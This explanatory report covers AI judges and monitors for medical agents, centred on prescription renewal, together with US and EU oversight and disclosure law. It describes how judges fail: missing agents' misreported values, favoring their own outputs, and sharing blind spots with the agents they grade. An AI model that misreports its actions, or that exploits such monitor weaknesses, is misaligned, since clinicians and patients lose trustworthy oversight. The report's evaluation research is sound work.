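The best-known set of medical grading criteria is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria written by physicians, according to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026). Each criterion adds or deducts points. For a patient with chest pain, one might add points for recommending emergency care and another might deduct points for reassuring the patient without asking any questions. The grader, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, checks whether the reply meets each criterion.

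OpenAI tested the grader against physicians on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalyzed the data, which include 60,896 physician judgments on 29,511 cases. Physicians answered "met" in 77 percent of the judgments, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 77 percent of the time.

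OpenAI therefore reported macro-F1, which does not reward always answering "met". F1 for "not met" combines the share of the physicians' "not met" judgments that the grader reproduced with the share of the grader's own "not met" verdicts that were right. Macro-F1 is the average of F1 for "met" and F1 for "not met", so the rarer answer counts as much as the common one. The grader that always answered "met" would score about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) obtained 0.707 when it repeated the test on 3,000 cases.

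GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another, but physicians disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases. They disagreed most often on criteria about asking the patient for more information (30.0 percent), followed by emergency referrals (25.8 percent). Both matter a great deal for an agent that renews prescriptions. Borgohain and Mariathas found that disagreement was more likely when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, but not when the medicine was uncertain. Giving graders the patient's chart might therefore help a little, although missing context explained only about 3 percent of the variation.

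Newer tests use the same approach. HealthBench Professional applies physician-written criteria to 525 conversations between clinicians and AI, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) set a rule in advance for accepting its judge. The judge's macro-F1 had to reach the lower quartile of the physician reviewers' scores, or its confidence interval had to include their average. This rule is better than none, but a judge can pass it while being less reliable than most of the reviewers.

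A HealthBench score also depends on the grader. *MeditronFO* (2026) replaced the GPT-4.1 grader with a smaller open model, Gemma-4-31B, and compared one AI model's scores with those OpenAI had published for it. Under the new grader, the model scored 6.9 points higher on the full benchmark and 11.6 higher on the hard questions, but 6.4 lower on the 34 shared criteria. A vendor's HealthBench score therefore means little unless the vendor names the grader.

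### Agreement statistics when harm is rare

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which the judge and the clinicians give the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects it for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement expected by chance depends on how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

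Suppose 1 percent of an agent's 10,000 interactions are unsafe. An AI judge that catches 90 percent of the unsafe interactions and wrongly flags 5 percent of the safe ones would catch 90 unsafe interactions and miss 10. It would also flag 495 safe interactions, so only about 15 percent of the 585 flagged interactions would be unsafe.

The Mayo Clinic judge had nearly the same rates as the judge in the example, catching 90.2 percent of the incorrect answers and wrongly flagging 5.4 percent of the correct ones. Yet 87 percent of its flags were right, because incorrect answers were common. The table compares these two judges with two worse ones.

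| Judge | Bad cases caught | Good cases flagged | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo Clinic judge | 322 of 357 | 50 of 928 | 93.4% | 0.84 |
| Judge in the example | 90 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 95.0% | 0.25 |
| Flags 100 cases, half of them correctly | 50 of 100 | 50 of 9,900 | 99.0% | 0.49 |
| Never flags anything | 0 of 100 | 0 of 9,900 | 99.0% | 0 |

No judge has higher raw agreement than the one that never flags anything. That judge scores poorly on kappa, but the judge that misses half of the harms scores higher on kappa than the one that misses a tenth. Some researchers also report Gwet's AC1, which falls less when labels are imbalanced, but the judge that never flags anything would score 0.99 on it. A clinic choosing a judge should therefore ask how many unsafe cases the test contained and how many the judge missed.

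*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports that AI judges' raw agreement with experts ranged from 66 to 96 percent across 13 studies, with a median of 83 percent. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), AI judges and clinicians assessed 95 conversations to see whether AI models gave in to simulated emergency patients. They agreed almost perfectly on that question, with kappas of 0.94 and 0.96. But two clinicians thought the model had avoided the issue in 5.3 and 10.5 percent of the conversations, respectively, and the panel of AI judges never used that label.

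An AI judge can also flag far too many safe answers. Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, used a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-nano, to look for overconfident medical answers. On 120 answers that physicians also reviewed, the judge flagged 44 percent as unsafe, while the physicians considered 6.7 percent unsafe. Only about 15 percent of the judge's flags were correct. In a separate set, it caught all six answers that most of the physicians considered unsafe, but six cases are too few to establish a high catch rate.

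Claude Sonnet 5 graded the same answers much less strictly than GPT-5.4-nano. The two judges agreed on 67 percent of them, with a kappa of only 0.19. Afrasyab also tested an instruction that told models not to give a definite answer without enough evidence. The measured reduction in unsafe answers was 24.7 percentage points with GPT-5.4-nano as the judge, but 13.1 with Claude Sonnet 5.

Many false alarms may still be acceptable, because a clinician who spends two minutes on each interaction can read the 585 flagged ones in about 20 hours, compared with 333 hours for all 10,000. But about six in seven of the flagged interactions would be harmless, and a clinician who keeps finding no problems may stop reading carefully.

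### What the judge can see

A judge that reads only an agent's final message cannot identify which steps the agent skipped. Ghafouri tested this with agand logs from *MedAgentBench*, the simulated record system. She copied correct runs and inserted one error into each copy, such as the wrong patient, a tenfold dose or a missing laboratory check, which produced 416 faulty runs. Six open models then judged the faulty and correct runs separately.

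When the judges saw only the final answer, they flagged 54 percent of the correct runs. This fell to 39 percent when they also saw the tool calls, and to 7 percent when they saw what the record system had returned. They also became much better at spotting errors that left the final answer unchanged. With only that answer, they flagged faulty and correct runs equally often. With the tool calls, they flagged faulty runs 46 percentage points more often than correct ones, and with the record system's responses, 81 points more often.

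Showing judges the agent's reasoning did not improve their overall performance, and it made them worse at noticing when an agent had misreported a value. Misreported values were the hardest errors to catch. Even with the full log, most of the judges flagged them in only 35 percent of cases. Ghafouri reviewed 40 runs that judges had passed as safe. In nine of them, the judge had written in its explanation that the reported value contradicted the record.

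Medical training did not help either. MedGemma, a version of Google's Gemma model trained for medicine, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges caught all nine.

Ordinary software found many of the errors the judges missed. Ghafouri wrote a program that checked the patient's identity, the required laboratory tests, the dose and whether the agent had submitted the orders it reported. It caught 71 percent of the inserted errors, a majority vote of the judges caught 87 percent, and the two together caught 97 percent. The combined figure is probably optimistic for real use, because the program's rules covered several of the kinds of error the study inserted. Still, a clinic should use a program for any rule it can state exactly, such as requiring a recent potassium result before a renewal.

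An AI judge or a program, like a human reviewer, cannot find a fact that is missing from everything it receives. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 49 studies and found none that tested whether judges took the patient's circumstances into account.

### Self-preference, wording and shared errors

AI models used as judges tend to favor their own outputs. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) first tested judges on criteria that a program could verify, such as a ban on commas. When outputs broke these rules, some judges were more than 50 percent more likely to pass their own than those of unrelated models. On HealthBench, self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points, and criteria about communication and emergency referrals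 were among the most susceptible. Panels of judges from different companies reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

A second study by Afrasyab (2026), *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, shows how this can make a model look safer. He deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations and checked whether models noticed that information was missing. GPT-5.5 rated 14 percent of its own replies overconfident, while judges from three other companies rated 30 percent of them overconfident. Part of this gap arose because GPT-5.5 graded every model leniently. The remaining difference of about 10 points could be due to chance in a sample this small.

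*PatientAgentBench* has the same weakness, because its two graders were also among the models it ranked.

A reply may be unsafe even if several AI judges approve it. In Afrasyab's study, all four judges approved 31 of the replies that clinicians also reviewed, and the stricter of two independent clinicians rejected about a quarter of these. The judges were too lenient by that clinician's standard, while GPT-5.4-nano was far too strict in the other study, so a clinic can't assume that a judge's mistakes will be overly cautious ones.

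Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, found a general preference for AI writing among language model judges. They tested six open models on German hospital documents. In comparisons of discharge summaries, experts preferred the human-written one 84.6 percent of the time, but a judge chosen for its close agreement with experts did so only 66.3 percent of the time. Some judges favored the AI summaries more strongly than did the model that wrote them, so self-recognition cannot fully explain the preference. Changing the order of the two summaries reversed 17 to 34 percent of verdicts, depending on the judge.

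Changing the instructions also affected the judges' accuracy, in ways that were hard to predict. Adding example judgments raised one model's detection of clinical errors by 16.7 percentage points and lowered another's by 14.8. Detailed rules made every model's quality ratings less accurate. But in *RubricsTree* (2026), which grades personal health agents, agreement with experts was higher with a structured set of criteria (kappa 0.79) than with more general principles (0.43). A clinic therefore has to retest its judge after any change to the instructions, even one that looks like an improvement.

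In the same German study, the most sensitive of six AI judges missed 10 percent of the major and critical errors in letters to cancer patients (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 18) and raised many false alarms. The least sensitive missed 87 percent. All six were open models, which hospitals can run on their own computers. The strongest commercial models might do better.

The most worrying errors are those that the judge and the agent share. If both models miss an interaction between two drugs, the agent will prescribe them together and the judge will approve. Li and colleagues warn that the two models may agree because they lack the same knowledge. Of the 49 studies they reviewed, 27 used only GPT models as judges, 13 involved no human experts and 36 did not test for bias. In Ghafouri's experiment, adding more judges helped only slightly because their errors largely overlapped. The best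 single judge's flagging rate was 81 percentage points higher for faulty runs than for correct ones, and the difference was about 85 points for all six judges combined.

### Before release, during a conversation and afterward

Before release, a judge can grade an agent's test conversations or its output on real cases in a silent trial. The judge's mistakes are least harmful at this stage, since a false alarm only takes up a reviewer's time. Pakull and colleagues think that even a biased judge may rank successive versions of a system consistently, as long as the judge, its instructions and the task stay the same.

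Live monitoring can stop an action before it takes effect. Hippocratic AI's system for phoning patients includes more than thirty supervising models for subjects such as overdoses, identity checks and escalation. According to Mukherjee and colleagues, some guide the conversation in real time, while others pause it for verification before a sensitive action. Software also checks the details of each tool call beforehand and confirms the result afterward, for example by looking up the appointment in the scheduling system. The company reports that errors in handing patients to a human fell from 7.4 percent with the main model alone to 0.07 percent with the full system.

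A live judge must decide quickly from only part of the conversation, and its false alarms affect patients. At the rates in the example, holding every flagged prescription would stop 90 unsafe renewals but delay 495 safe ones, and a long delay can also harm a patient. A clinic therefore needs staff who can release held prescriptions quickly, or it should limit holds to the most dangerous errors.

An audit afterward comes too late to stop the agent's action, but the judge can use the whole conversation and what happened next, such as a pharmacy's refusal or a second call from the patient. Doctronic has promised that a language model will review every conversation, which would be an audit of this kind if the review runs after the prescription has gone out. Poursoltan and colleagues recommend looking for missed and delayed escalations and using them to revise the rules for handing cases to a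 human. Pakull and colleagues suggest storing each verdict in the hospital's record system along with the judge's version, its instructions and the time. An investigator could then reconstruct why a judge had passed a harmful prescription renewal.

There is less evidence for live monitoring and routine audits than for grading. Only one of the 49 studies that Li and colleagues reviewed involved an AI judge used in production.

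### Whether judges can replace human sampling

*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* used a panel of models to check the facts in clinical summaries. It concluded that such a panel can reliably reproduce expert judgment and is a practical way to monitor safety continuously. If that is right, a clinic might no longer need people to read a random sample of conversations.

The arithmetic partly supports this. Clinicians who read a random 1,000 of the 10,000 interactions would see about ten of the 100 unsafe ones. If they instead read the 585 that the judge flagged, they would see 90 with about 40 percent less reading, although they might not recognize all of them as unsafe.

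But to do this calculation, the clinic has to know that the judge catches 90 percent of unsafe interactions, and it can learn that only by having people check cases the judge did not flag. The figure can also change when the vendor updates the agent or the judge, or when different patients start using the service. Collaco et al. and Pakull et al. both conclude that judges should direct clinicians' attention, not replace their review.

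Their conclusion seems right, but the human sample could have a different main purpose, which is to test the judge. Most of it should then come from the unflagged interactions. In the example, ten of the 9,415 unflagged interactions are unsafe, so a clinician who reads 500 at random has only about a 42 percent chance of seeing at least one. If the judge's catch rate had fallen to 50 percent, 50 of the unflagged interactions would be unsafe, and that chance would be about 93 percent. A sample of 500 can therefore reveal a large drop in the judge's catch rate but not a small one. To measure smaller changes, a clinic could test the judge with planted errors, as it can with its human reviewers.

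## What the law requires of oversight and disclosure

No single statute covers an agent that reads a chart, questions a patient and sends a prescription. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software, and the states decide who may practice medicine. Newer state laws address AI in insurance, therapy and messages to patients. The European Union has a general AI law that applies in addition to its rules for medical devices and personal data.

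Under several of these rules, a requirement that protects the patient no longer applies if a human reviews the AI's work. How much protection the patient loses depends on how good the review is.

### When software counts as a medical device

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product, including software, is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, among other purposes. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA regulates only a subset of AI in health care as medical devices. One reason is that the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of software from the definition, including programs for billing and appointment schedules.

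Congress also took out some software that advises clinicians. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency revised in January, explains the four conditions such software has to meet:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a laboratory instrument or sensor.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines.
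3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

An agent that reads laboratory results and a medication list will usually meet the first two criteria, since a potassium value in the chart, for example, is medical information. Readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern, so software that analyzes them remains a device. Blood-pressure readings that a patient takes at home could count as either, depending on how frequent they are, and the FDA acknowledges a continuum.

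The fourth condition is the most demanding. The agency recommends a plain-language description of what the software is for, what data it needs, and how its developer built and tested it. It also recommends that the output show the professional the relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unexpected data. An approval screen that hides the fact that a search for potassium results found nothing would have trouble meeting this condition.

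Software for time-critical decisions fails the fourth condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning. The FDA bases this partly on automation bias, which it expects to be worse under time pressure. However, the law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency has never defined "time-critical".

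The condition concerns what the maker intends the software to enable, so a physician who approves 200 renewals an hour without reading them does not turn exempt software into a device. But a vendor that advertised that speed would find it hard to argue that it intended physicians to review each recommendation independently.

### Applying the test to an agent that acts

The guidance covers recommendations, has no example of an agent that sends orders, and is not legally binding. Its reasoning can still be applied to the lisinopril renewal one function at a time, as the FDA does with products that combine device functions with other functions.

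Booking the follow-up is probably administrative work and outside device law. Recommending a renewal to a physician, with the potassium value and its date on the screen, could well meet all four conditions. Until January, recommending only one option was a problem because the agency treated a specific treatment output as a directive. The agency still treats it that way, but no longer intends to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is software that recommends a particular antibiotic for a professional to consider.

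Preparing the prescription for a physician's signature is harder to classify. If the physician can see the evidence and change the order, the function resembles the agency's examples of treatment plans that a professional should review, revise and finalize. But if a lower dose or a different drug is a realistic alternative, renewal is not the only appropriate option, and the software may be issuing a directive.

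An agent that sends the prescription by itself clearly does not qualify. It fails the third condition because it makes no recommendation to a professional, and nobody reviews the basis for its decision before it takes effect. Giving recommendations to the patient instead does not help, because the FDA considers software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers to be a device. The company then needs another argument that the agent falls outside device law, or needs the FDA to refrain from enforcing that law.

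An autonomous agent can be sold legally as a medical device, and federal device law doesn't require a clinician to approve each of its actions. In 2018, for example, the FDA authorized a program that detects diabetic retinopathy without a clinician interpreting the image. Depending on the risk, a developer may have to submit evidence before selling a device, and then report malfunctions and injuries. The law excuses software from these duties when a clinician can check its advice, so the clinician's review replaces the FDA's. Physicians often followed wrong advice in the trials in Pakistan and dermatology, which suggests that their review can be a weak substitute.

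### The FDA's position on AI prescribing

The FDA has taken no formal position on whether an AI agent may renew prescriptions. In a July Associated Press story, an FDA spokesperson said the agency had not authorized any AI chatbots. The AP described the FDA's approach as hands-off. Doctronic regards its service as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Its executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

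Their position is hard to reconcile with how the company has described its product. According to *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA*, the system is supposed to conduct an assessment that "mirrors the clinical decision-making process a licensed physician would follow", which is an intended medical use. Even if a state could permit software to practice medicine, that permission would not by itself remove the software from the federal definition of a device. The FDA has wide discretion over which devices it pursues, but Utah cannot count on the agency continuing not to act.

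According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the company UpDoc announced on June 25, 2026, that the FDA had cleared what UpDoc called the first medical device software with patient-facing language models. The spokesperson's statement came less than two weeks later. The likely explanation is that the agency did not regard UpDoc's product as a general chatbot. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, describes a product whose language model talks to the patient under a clinician's supervision, with a fixed protocol limiting its choice of treatment.

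In August, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices and took comments until October 19. The agency's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not change policy. The paper is still the best indication of how the FDA might treat agents.

The paper rates each function on two scales: how independently it acts, and how much harm a wrong output could do. The first scale runs from giving general information to acting without supervision. Innolitics reports that the paper's examples include an agent that prescribes antibiotics by itself for confirmed strep throat, which the agency ranks below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. A lisinopril renewal would presumably rank near the strep example, though the risk of a swollen airway or very high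 potassium could raise its rating. Software for patients may also rank higher because patients can't check its output, and telling them to consult a doctor would not lower the rating.

The paper proposes testing whether agents recognize tool errors and stop for human approval before irreversible actions. It would count sending either too many or too few patients to the emergency room as a failure. A language model could help grade the tests if it were independent of both the company seeking authorization and the developer of the model under test. The automated judge at Mayo Clinic would probably not qualify, because it ran on the same Google model as the assistant it graded.

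According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's paper doesn't settle which functions are devices, or how the two scales correspond to the existing classes of low, moderate and high risk. The agency also sought comments on accepting more uncertainty before launch if devices are monitored more closely afterward. Innolitics, which had lobbied for this approach, thinks it would produce better evidence at lower cost. It would if someone looked for harm after launch, but Doctronic's contract in Utah does not require that.

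### Decisions that states reserve for people

Even an FDA-authorized agent would need permission to prescribe. Federal law allows a pharmacy to dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner licensed to administer it, and states issue those licenses. ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025) describes H.R. 238, a bill that would let AI qualify as such a practitioner if the state authorized it and the FDA approved it. The bill went to a House committee in January 2025 and has not become law.

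California applies its licensing rules without a waiver. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) states that only a licensed natural person may practice medicine there, and that AI may not diagnose or treat, though physicians may use it as a tool. A prescription also requires an appropriate prior examination of the patient, which need not be in person or in real time as long as remote care meets the professional standard. A physician in Los Angeles could therefore renew lisinopril after reading answers that an agent had collected, but the agent could not lawfully make the decision by itself.

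California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979 on September 30, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment* (2026), the bill that lawmakers passed bars health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices from using AI to independently perform any clinical function that requires a license, or to direct unlicensed staff in such work. Without the second restriction, a clinic could have hired a medical assistant to carry out the agent's instructions.

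AB 1979 allows an agent to prepare a prescription for approval (A2 on the five-level scale of authority) but not to send one on its own (A3). Automated reminders and record updates remain legal. It is less clear whether a phone agent may decide how urgently a caller needs help. If California law reserves that decision for nurses, the agent may collect the caller's symptoms but not judge their urgency.

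Lawmakers weakened a different part of the bill, the duty concerning professionals' independent judgment. The California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026), an analysis of the April version, describes a duty to ensure that a professional exercised independent judgment when approving a decision based on software. The July version, analyzed by the Medical Board of California, only requires a clinic to take reasonable steps so that professionals keep the ability to exercise it. A physician who could have rejected a renewal but never read it would satisfy the later wording more easily.

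The California Nurses Association, which sponsored the bill, objected to arrangements in which AI makes the decision and a clinician signs off, and wanted "a human in command" instead. The bill's author, Mia Bonta, also doubted that a human in the loop was enough, citing a 2023 experiment in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73 to 62 percent when they worked with a biased model. On the other side, a coalition that included Kaiser Permanente and the record-system company Epic told the Assembly that health systems would have to inventory many existing tools, redesign or disable some, and document independent judgment. The change in wording addresses part of that complaint by requiring less of reviewers.

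Newsom vetoed two related bills. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), AB 2575 would have protected clinicians who override decision support and addressed responsibility when they don't. SB 903 would have let AI score a mental health questionnaire but required a professional to interpret the result. California clinicians thus have a law that preserves their judgment, but not the specific protection AB 2575 would have given them for overriding their employer's software.

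Illinois went further for psychotherapy with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025. The act bars AI from making independent therapeutic decisions and from conducting therapeutic communication with clients. Because the ban covers the conversation itself, an AI therapist would be illegal even if a professional reviewed the transcripts afterward. A licensed professional may use AI for paperwork and may consider an AI-drafted treatment plan, but must review and approve the plan. If the software records or transcribes sessions, the professional must tell the client in writing what it is used for and get the client's consent. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

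Since January 2025, California's SB 1120 has barred health plans and insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent professional must make those decisions based on the individual patient's circumstances. Software may still approve requests automatically. Allowing automatic approvals makes sense in insurance, where a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money, but it would make less sense for prescriptions, where a wrong approval is more dangerous than a wrong refusal.

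A professional's signature on a denial also shows little about how long the review took. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request that software had marked for denial. SB 1120 requires the professional to evaluate the clinical issues, which takes longer than 1.2 seconds, but it sets no minimum time. State insurance laws like this one also generally do not apply to employers that pay for their workers' care themselves.

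Other states are moving toward giving AI more autonomy. The Associated Press reported in July that Texas and Wyoming were also waiving rules for AI, and that lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere had introduced bills to license AI medical services. Many of the bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that supports AI. Utah's prescription renewal pilot operates under a waiver of this kind, so it is legal only in Utah. A company that wants to offer the same renewals in Utah and California needs a different system of oversight in each state.

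### When patients must receive a notice

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, is the most detailed American rule on telling patients about AI. It applies when a health facility, clinic or physician's office uses generative AI to produce a written or spoken message about a patient's health. Appointment, billing and other clerical messages are outside it. AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 3030* (2024) reproduces the text, which sets out where the notice goes:

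- at the beginning of each letter, email or other occasional message
- on display throughout a continuous online chat or a video
- aloud at the start and the end of an audio message or call

The message must also include clear instructions for reaching a human provider, an employee or another appropriate person. These instructions help patients more than the notice alone, because someone with a swollen lip needs to know whom to call. The law does not require patients' consent or give them a right to have a human handle the request instead.

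A message needs neither the notice nor the instructions if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" it. JD Supra's *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI* notes that the review must happen before the message is sent. A clinic that samples conversations the next day must therefore still provide the notice. The exemption makes sense because a physician who reads a draft and sends it has adopted it as their own, just as they would a letter written by an assistant.

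But the statute does not define a proper review. It sets no minimum time and does not require the provider to have the chart open. In Google's test of delayed approval, reviewing physicians often failed to edit the patient message appropriately. Those messages would have qualified for the exemption, so the patient would have received a flawed AI draft without being told that AI wrote it or how to reach a person.

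A second California law, AB 489, addresses the risk that patients mistake the software for a clinician. Since January 2026, developers and operators of AI may not use titles, letters or phrases that imply a health care license. An agent can probably sign its messages "Dr. Lee's office", but it cannot sign them "Dr. Lee" unless Dr. Lee sent the message. California has no broader duty to tell patients about AI in their physician's practice, according to the Medical Board of California, although other laws may apply, such as those on recording visits.

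Texas has two disclosure rules, and human review does not remove the duty to disclose under either. Under SB 1188, in force since September 2025, a practitioner who uses AI to help with diagnosis or treatment recommendations must tell patients so and must review the records that AI creates. HB 149, in force since January 2026, covers AI used "in relation to" a health care service or treatment, which is broad enough to include a program that only drafts notes. The provider must give notice in plain language no later than the day the service begins or, in an emergency, as soon as reasonably possible. One line on an intake form could meet this requirement, but a patient may have forgotten it by the time an agent phones months later.

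Utah's generative AI statute is narrower. Since its amendment in 2025, people in licensed occupations have to disclose generative AI prominently at the start of a high-risk interaction, such as one that collects health data and gives medical advice. In other commercial conversations, a business only has to answer truthfully when a consumer clearly asks whether they are dealing with AI. The statute defines generative AI partly as producing output "with limited or no human oversight", so a clinic could argue that a closely supervised system falls outside it. That reading would link oversight to disclosure, much as California's law does. The contract for Utah's prescription renewal pilot requires more disclosure than the statute.

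### Ten messages from one agent

The effect of AB 3030 depends on how many messages an agent sends and which of them a clinician reads. Suppose the lisinopril agent works for a California clinic and sends ten text messages. A physician approves the prescription and reads the message that explains it, and a nurse reads the message about the new test result.

| Message | About the patient's health? | Read by a licensed provider first? | AI notice required? |
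|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirms that the request arrived | No | No | No |
| 2. Asks about dizziness and swelling | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3. Asks about potassium supplements | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4. Explains that the last potassium test is too old | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5. Offers times for a blood test | No | No | No |
| 6. Confirms the booking | No | No | No |
| 7. Explains the renewed prescription | Yes | Yes | No |
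| 8. Gives the pharmacy's opening hours | No | No | No |
| 9. Reports the new potassium result | Yes | Yes | No |
| 10. Asks about side effects a week later | Yes | No, only in a later sample | Yes |

AI wrote all ten messages, but the patient sees the notice on only four. A reasonable patient would conclude that a person wrote the other six, including the two that matter most. The four notices make this mistake more likely, because a patient who has learned that the clinic labels AI messages will assume that an unlabeled message came from a person.

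The physician's approval of the prescription doesn't exempt any of the messages, because the exemption applies to a communication that a provider has read, and the prescription is an order in the record, not a communication. Approving a plan as a bundle doesn't exempt the messages either if the agent writes them afterward, since nobody has reviewed them.

The notice requirement depends on the channel. In a single chat window, the clinic has to display the notice throughout the interaction, so the patient would see it even beside messages that the physician and nurse had read. On the phone, the agent would have to give the notice at the start and end of the call. The exemption for messages a clinician has read is practically useless for voice agents, because a clinician cannot read a spoken reply before the patient hears it.

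A clinic with many renewals has little reason to spend extra staff time qualifying for the exemption. Six of the ten messages for each renewal concern the patient's health. At 30 seconds each, reading them for 10,000 renewals would take 500 hours, while adding a standard notice takes almost no effort. The exemption matters most where clinicians already read every draft, as with replies to patients' portal messages, because it removes the notice there without giving patients any new protection.

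Under the Texas rules, one notice before the service begins would cover all ten messages, and the patient would receive it even if a physician had read every message. Utah would require a prominent notice before the agent began collecting symptoms. A clinic working in all three states could label everything the agent sends. Nothing in California's AB 3030 prevents it from labeling reviewed messages too, for instance as drafted by AI and checked by a named nurse.

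### The European Union's three layers

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between the provider, which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. For a renewal agent, these would usually be the software company and the hospital. Their main duties depend on whether the system is high-risk. Medical software is normally high-risk if the Medical Device Regulation requires an outside assessment, as it does for most software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. EU law has no close equivalent to the American exemption for software that a clinician can check.

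Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The oversight measures must match the system's risk, context of use and degree of autonomy. Article 14 does not require a physician to approve each prescription in advance. A hospital could review a low-risk action afterwards, but this oversight would probably not be effective if the patient had taken the tablets before anyone could reverse the output.

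Article 26 requires the hospital to monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A nurse who notices the same error in 50 charts but cannot suspend the agent lacks the necessary authority.

Article 26 also requires that people be told when a high-risk system makes or assists in decisions about them, but only for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. These include triage of emergency patients, eligibility for public health services, and risk assessment and pricing in health insurance. A system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device is not on that list. A hospital would therefore have to tell emergency patients about triage software, but Article 26 would not require it to tell patients about an ordinary renewal agent.

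Article 50 partly fills this gap. If an AI system interacts directly with people, its provider must design it so that they are told they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. This would cover the agent's chat with the lisinopril patient, whatever the agent's risk class. It probably would not cover an email that AI drafted and a physician sent, because the patient never interacts with the system. Article 50 also has an exemption that resembles California's. Publishers need not label AI-written text on matters of public interest if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

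Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required AI to be identified in conversations since August 2, 2026. The high-risk duties for Annex III uses were due to apply the same day, but the EU's 2026 amendments postponed them to December 2, 2027, and postponed those for AI in medical devices from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. A December 2025 European Commission proposal would remove medical devices from the direct scope of the high-risk requirements and rely more on device law, so Articles 14 and 26 may never apply to them in their present form.

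Device law and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already apply. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions, but a decision that uses health data generally needs the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The patient must also be able to reach a human, state their view and contest the decision. An agent that refuses a prescription renewal by itself would very likely fall under this rule. One that grants a renewal may too, since taking a drug has a significant effect.

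Human involvement can take a decision outside Article 22, but European data protection authorities require that involvement to be meaningful and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the result. In the *SCHUFA* case in 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that an automated credit score was itself a decision when a lender drew heavily on it. The same argument could apply to a physician who approves nearly everything in a queue within seconds. Of the rules that relax when a human takes part, Article 22 has the clearest safeguard against review in name only.

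### Who answers for harm

If the lisinopril patient collapses because the agent missed a high potassium result, the clinician, the hospital or clinic, and the developer might have to pay, and so might the insurer if it refused necessary care. American courts have not settled how to divide responsibility for an agent that acts without case-by-case approval, so lawyers have to argue from older cases.

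A clinician is liable for negligence if they failed to act as a reasonably careful colleague would have and thereby harmed the patient. Relying on software is not a complete defense. If a careful physician would have noticed that the potassium result was missing, a physician who approved the software's output without noticing could be liable. The case is harder when almost nobody would have caught the error in the time available. The clinician may then have met the professional standard, and the patient's better claim is against whoever allowed so little time for review.

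The responsible party is often the hospital, which is liable for its employees' negligence. Courts in many states also recognize a hospital's own duty to maintain safe systems. A patient could argue that the hospital bought an agent without testing it, ignored a rising error rate, or gave one physician 200 renewals an hour to review. The measurements that make an agent safer can also be used as evidence against the hospital. A hospital that plants errors to test its reviewers, learns that they catch only 60 percent, and changes nothing will be harder to defend in court than one that never tested them, though the second hospital's patients are no safer.

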